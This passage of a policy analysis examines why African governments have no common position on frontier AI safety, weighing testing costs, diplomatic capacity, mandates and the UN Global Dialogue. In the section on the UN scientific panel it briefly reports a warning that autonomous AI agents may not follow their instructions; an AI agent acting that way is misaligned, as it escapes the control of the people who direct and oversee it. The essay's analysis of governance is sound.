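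5. **Countries that cannot test imported systems depend on other people's evidence.** That evidence may leave out their languages and public services. Orembo partly blames governments outside the network, which she says deny themselves a chance to shape the agenda.

Orembo concludes that Africa needs institutions that can produce their own safety evidence, preferably through a regional institute. This conclusion follows reasonably well from the premises, but the argument is weaker as an explanation for the lack of a common position, which is not Orembo's main subject. If African governments agree that the agenda ignores their problems, they have a good reason to unite and demand a different one.

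The evidence for this explanation is also mixed. African signatures increased as the summits moved from severe risks towards access and skills, which is consistent with it. But only 12 of Africa's 54 UN members endorsed the New Delhi summit's declaration, even though that summit had a development agenda. And the presidents of Kenya and South Africa signed the September 2026 call for control of frontier models.

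Some deployment risks also come from African governments. *Priorities for Africa* (Tombe and Kilungu, 2026) gives an example of state abuse of AI from Kenya's 2024 tax protests, when networks of accounts used AI-generated images to promote pro-government messages. A government that uses AI against its critics may not want other countries to examine how it deploys the technology. Such reluctance could make a common position on deployment risk harder to reach than Orembo's argument suggests, although there is no direct evidence that it has.

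### Why frontier risks matter to African countries

*Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (2024), by Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, argues that advanced AI threatens countries in the Global South too, in reply to the idea that frontier AI mainly concerns rich countries. Grace Chege of the ILINA Program, an African research group, cites the paper in an essay for the American think tank Brookings. Chege considers African countries particularly vulnerable as AI becomes more capable, and poorly equipped to enforce safeguards against chemical, biological and nuclear threats.

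Frontier models can harm countries that do not build them. Someone abroad could use a model to help release a disease that spreads across borders, or to attack a hospital's computers. The damage would then depend partly on how quickly doctors could identify the disease or engineers could restore the computers, and poorer countries often have fewer doctors and engineers.

Some risks do not fit into only one of the two groups. A model's ability to write malicious code is a model risk, but the harm it causes depends on local defences. When a safeguard works in English but fails in Kiswahili, the failure is due partly to the model and partly to where people use it. Orembo calls risk "relational" and accepts that the dangers of frontier models deserve serious attention, so Orembo's disagreement with Abungu and colleagues is mostly about priorities.

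Researchers from other regions disagree about the same question. In Brookings' *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025), a webinar transcript, Ben Kereopa-Yorke complained that the safety movement feared future systems while data centres were already using scarce water and power in the Pacific. Jam Kraprayoon, speaking about Southeast Asia, worried that frontier models would strengthen the criminal networks behind online scams. Chege defines AI safety as preventing harm to society from frontier systems, including present harms that could grow, which covers both concerns to some extent.

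If Abungu and colleagues are right, African governments have more reason to take a position on frontier AI than many of them seem to think. But governments act on the dangers they notice, and Chege describes a "disinterest in AI safety within the region". She says that most AI funding goes to problems in health, farming and education, and proposes presenting safety as part of that work. For example, researchers could show an education company how a model that spreads false information would damage its lessons and reputation.

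### The cost of testing and taking part

Testing frontier models takes resources that few African countries have. Chege cites a survey of African data scientists on the Zindi platform, in which only 1% had their own graphics processors, the chips used to train and run AI models, and another 4% paid to use them remotely. Most of those who paid could afford about $1,000 a month, enough for roughly two hours a day on an old chip. The other 95% used ordinary laptops or free services with tight limits.

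Developers also decide who can study their models, so money alone would not solve the problem. Sienka Dounia, a safety researcher at ILINA, told Chege that companies are often sceptical when he asks for access. Chege suggests that African researchers could improve their chances of getting access by specialising in something the companies need, such as tests in languages their staff do not speak.

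These shortages probably help explain why Kenya is the network's only African member, and why it has no recorded role in running the models during joint tests. They are a much weaker explanation for the lack of a common position. A government can say that companies should test their models before release without having a powerful computer. All 27 EU members endorsed the New Delhi declaration, although most of them have no safety institute. The AU also has a common position on another technical subject, international law in cyberspace.

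A shortage of experts is also a reason to work together, but it could limit what a common position says. Officials without an adviser on biological risks may prefer to leave detailed thresholds to others. This explanation is plausible, but no African government seems to have given it.

The cost of diplomacy may matter more than the cost of computing. Nalwoga lists Africa's difficulties as including limited money for regular attendance at international meetings and weak coordination between governments, companies and civil society. Visas are another obstacle. At a UN meeting in Geneva in July 2026, a speaker from an Indian research centre said he was replacing a colleague who could not get a visa in time.

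Attendance at that meeting fits this explanation. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, 163 countries sent delegations. If all were UN members, only 30 members were absent, so at least 24 African states must have attended. Six African governments are on record as attending the New Delhi summit, though that record is incomplete. Many African governments already have diplomats in Geneva, which makes a meeting there much cheaper to attend.

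The cost of attending cannot easily explain why so few African governments endorsed the New Delhi declaration, since a government could probably have added its name without sending anyone.

### Little to bargain for and nobody to bargain

A common position is most useful when governments can get something in return for it. In a UN vote, 54 African states can decide the result if they vote together. Summit declarations are not put to a vote, so the host can publish one with whichever governments agree, and an African government that likes the text can sign it alone. The declarations also usually offer no money or legal rights that a bloc could bargain for.

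Governments can gain more from separate deals than from a common position. Britain announced aid for AI projects in Africa on the first day of the Bletchley summit, and Kenya has made its own agreements with the United States and Anthropic. Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026) warns that "selective incentives" can divide African countries. It predicts that they will keep negotiating individually unless a binding common framework makes the AU's strategy their starting point.

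Research ICT Africa also points out that several international organisations have overlapping AI projects, which lets governments choose whichever forum suits them. A rich country can follow all of these projects, but a small foreign ministry could find it difficult even to decide where to present a common position.

The lack of a continental mandate is better documented than any calculation about bargaining. The AU's strategy lets the Commission coordinate Africa's participation in AI talks, but it does not name a negotiator. In a submission to the UN, the African Observatory on Responsible AI complained that existing frameworks lack "clear enforceable mandates at continental levels". Projects start from scratch, run out of money and collapse, and then someone starts another. The observatory wanted a permanent body for AI governance, either within an existing organisation such as Smart Africa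 or as a separate new organisation.

This submission followed consultations with African experts, many of them academics. Several were from the Global Center on AI Governance, which also led the white paper proposing an African safety institute. The submission is therefore well informed, but it draws on a familiar group and does not represent the views of African governments.

The voluntary nature of the summits is a less convincing explanation. The Kigali declaration was also voluntary, yet 52 African states signed it (49 according to Okolo and Raji), far more than at any summit. African leaders evidently thought a voluntary text was worth the effort when they were writing it themselves. The observatory also argues that non-binding positions can influence governments outside the region that adopts them.

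Explaining the lack of a common African position by the lack of a mandate is partly circular, because the same governments would have to provide both. The missing mandate is still a practical obstacle, since a Commission official who receives a draft declaration two weeks before a summit cannot negotiate on behalf of 55 governments that have not discussed it.

African governments may also be discussing frontier AI in private. Tombe and Kilungu report that African policymakers debate autonomous weapons mostly in private, but there is no public evidence of similar conversations about frontier AI.

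### The UN Global Dialogue

The last explanation is that African states would rather discuss AI at the UN. In August 2025, the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Neither can make binding rules. The dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and will meet again in New York in May 2027.

According to the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the opening session that "for the first time, every country has a seat". This was a slight exaggeration, since UNESCO's members had adopted a global recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, but the meeting did differ from a summit open only to invited guests.

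Developing countries had already spoken jointly there. Uruguay delivered the *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) for a bloc that includes most African states. The group called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" and the UN "the most legitimate and inclusive forum" for cooperation. It asked for permanent training programmes, new funding and help with technology. It also recognised the need for safe AI and human oversight, but said countries would need support to put these principles into practice.

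The G77 had also prepared for the meeting. In an April statement on the dialogue's themes and structure, it asked for travel support for representatives of developing countries. African governments have lacked this kind of early coordination before the summits.

### What African delegates said in Geneva

The clearest evidence on safety comes from the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, a machine-generated transcript of the session on safe and trustworthy AI. Ten governments spoke from the floor, including South Africa and Ethiopia. The chairs also called on Botswana and Togo, but the transcript contains no speech from either country.

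South Africa's delegate said that AI was advancing much faster than governments could make policy, and that the main need was for "better coordinated, adaptive, and inclusive governance". The delegate credited the OECD's principles and the EU's AI law with helping to establish shared safety standards. Orembo reports that South Africa also demanded frameworks that reflect the realities of developing countries. South Africa was asking to improve the existing system and give poorer countries more say in it.

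Ethiopia's delegate argued that countries could not make their rules compatible through "isolated national efforts", and that different standards and unequal access to expertise could widen the gap between rich and poor countries. Ethiopia was arguably the government best placed to speak for Africa in that session. Its delegate mentioned that the AU had named Ethiopia's prime minister its champion for AI, but presented the speech as Ethiopia's own view.

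Other Africans also spoke in Geneva. The G20 Interfaith Forum (2026) reported that Thigo urged countries in the global South to "step up" and make sure everyone was included. *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 1, Part 2* reported that Lacina Koné, who runs Smart Africa, called for mandatory reporting and stronger international frameworks to monitor harms during a discussion of AI's ecological footprint. His proposal was fairly demanding, but it concerned the environment, and Smart Africa's members have not authorised the alliance to negotiate for them on AI.

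South Africa and Ethiopia both wanted more cooperation and a larger role for developing countries. These goals are compatible with each other and with the G77's statement, so a common African text was probably possible. Neither country's delegate took a detailed position on when a frontier model is too dangerous to release, which would have been harder to agree on.

### What the UN scientific panel found

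The UN panel has 40 members, who serve as individual experts. Eight are African, according to Tombe and Kilungu. That is 20% of the seats, below Africa's 28% share of UN member states but well above its share of signatures on any summit text.

The panel presented a preliminary report in Geneva. Bilge Demirköz, a panel member, told the safety session that developing countries suffer most when rules and evidence are fragmented. They rely on systems that they cannot inspect, audit or adapt to their own cultures. The panel had found about 40 sets of governance rules and ethical guidelines. People rarely test whether these work, and those who do are often the companies that make the AI systems.

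Costa Rica's science minister, who co-chaired the session, cited a further finding that 118 countries, mainly in the global South, are not "meaningfully engaged" in the main international discussions on AI governance. This supports the complaints about exclusion, although the number depends on what counts as meaningful. A country that signs a declaration without helping to write it could reasonably be counted as engaged or not.

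The panel's findings include evidence of both deployment risk and model risk. Orembo reports that the panel found evidence that AI is less predictable in places with few resources. A delegate from the Universal Postal Union, the UN's postal agency, said the panel had also warned that there is no scientific guarantee that autonomous agents will follow their instructions. Demirköz wanted evaluators to examine whole systems, including the tools and users around a model. This would cover both a failed medical translation and an agent that does not follow instructions.

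Frontier risk stays on the agenda when the discussion moves to the UN. Guterres made safety the first of his four priorities and called for "common baselines for frontier systems". He also asked for money to build skills and computing power in developing countries. African governments could support both proposals without choosing between safety and development.

### Whether African states prefer the UN

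The turnout in Geneva and the G77's statement suggest that African governments find the UN a more natural place to discuss AI. There they have permanent diplomats, established groups and the same formal standing as richer states. However, the dialogue did not exist when governments met at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris. In September 2024, UN members committed to starting it in the Global Digital Compact, so some governments could have been waiting for it by the Paris summit. At Bletchley and Seoul, only a more general preference for the UN could have influenced them.

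Kenya and South Africa seem to use the UN alongside smaller groups. Their presidents signed the September call as individual leaders, and Kenya remains in the network of safety institutes. Britain and France also use both, so a government's active role in one forum is weak evidence that it opposes another.

The larger problem is that the UN has not yet produced a common African position either. In its plan for the plenary meetings, described in its *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, the UN invited "national and regional perspectives", but in the session on safety nobody spoke for the AU or the African Group, the bloc of African states at the UN. Someone may have done so elsewhere in the programme, but no separate African statement appears to have been published.

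The G77 may be part of the reason. If it already asks for the money, training and influence that African governments want, they have less need to negotiate a text of their own. But a bloc of developing countries from several continents is unlikely to spend much time on African languages, or on who should speak for the AU.

The next dialogue, in New York in May 2027, is a month before the Geneva AI summit. If African governments present a common position in New York but not in Geneva, that would be good evidence that the forum matters. If they present one at neither, the more likely obstacle is that they still haven't agreed on what to say or who should say it.
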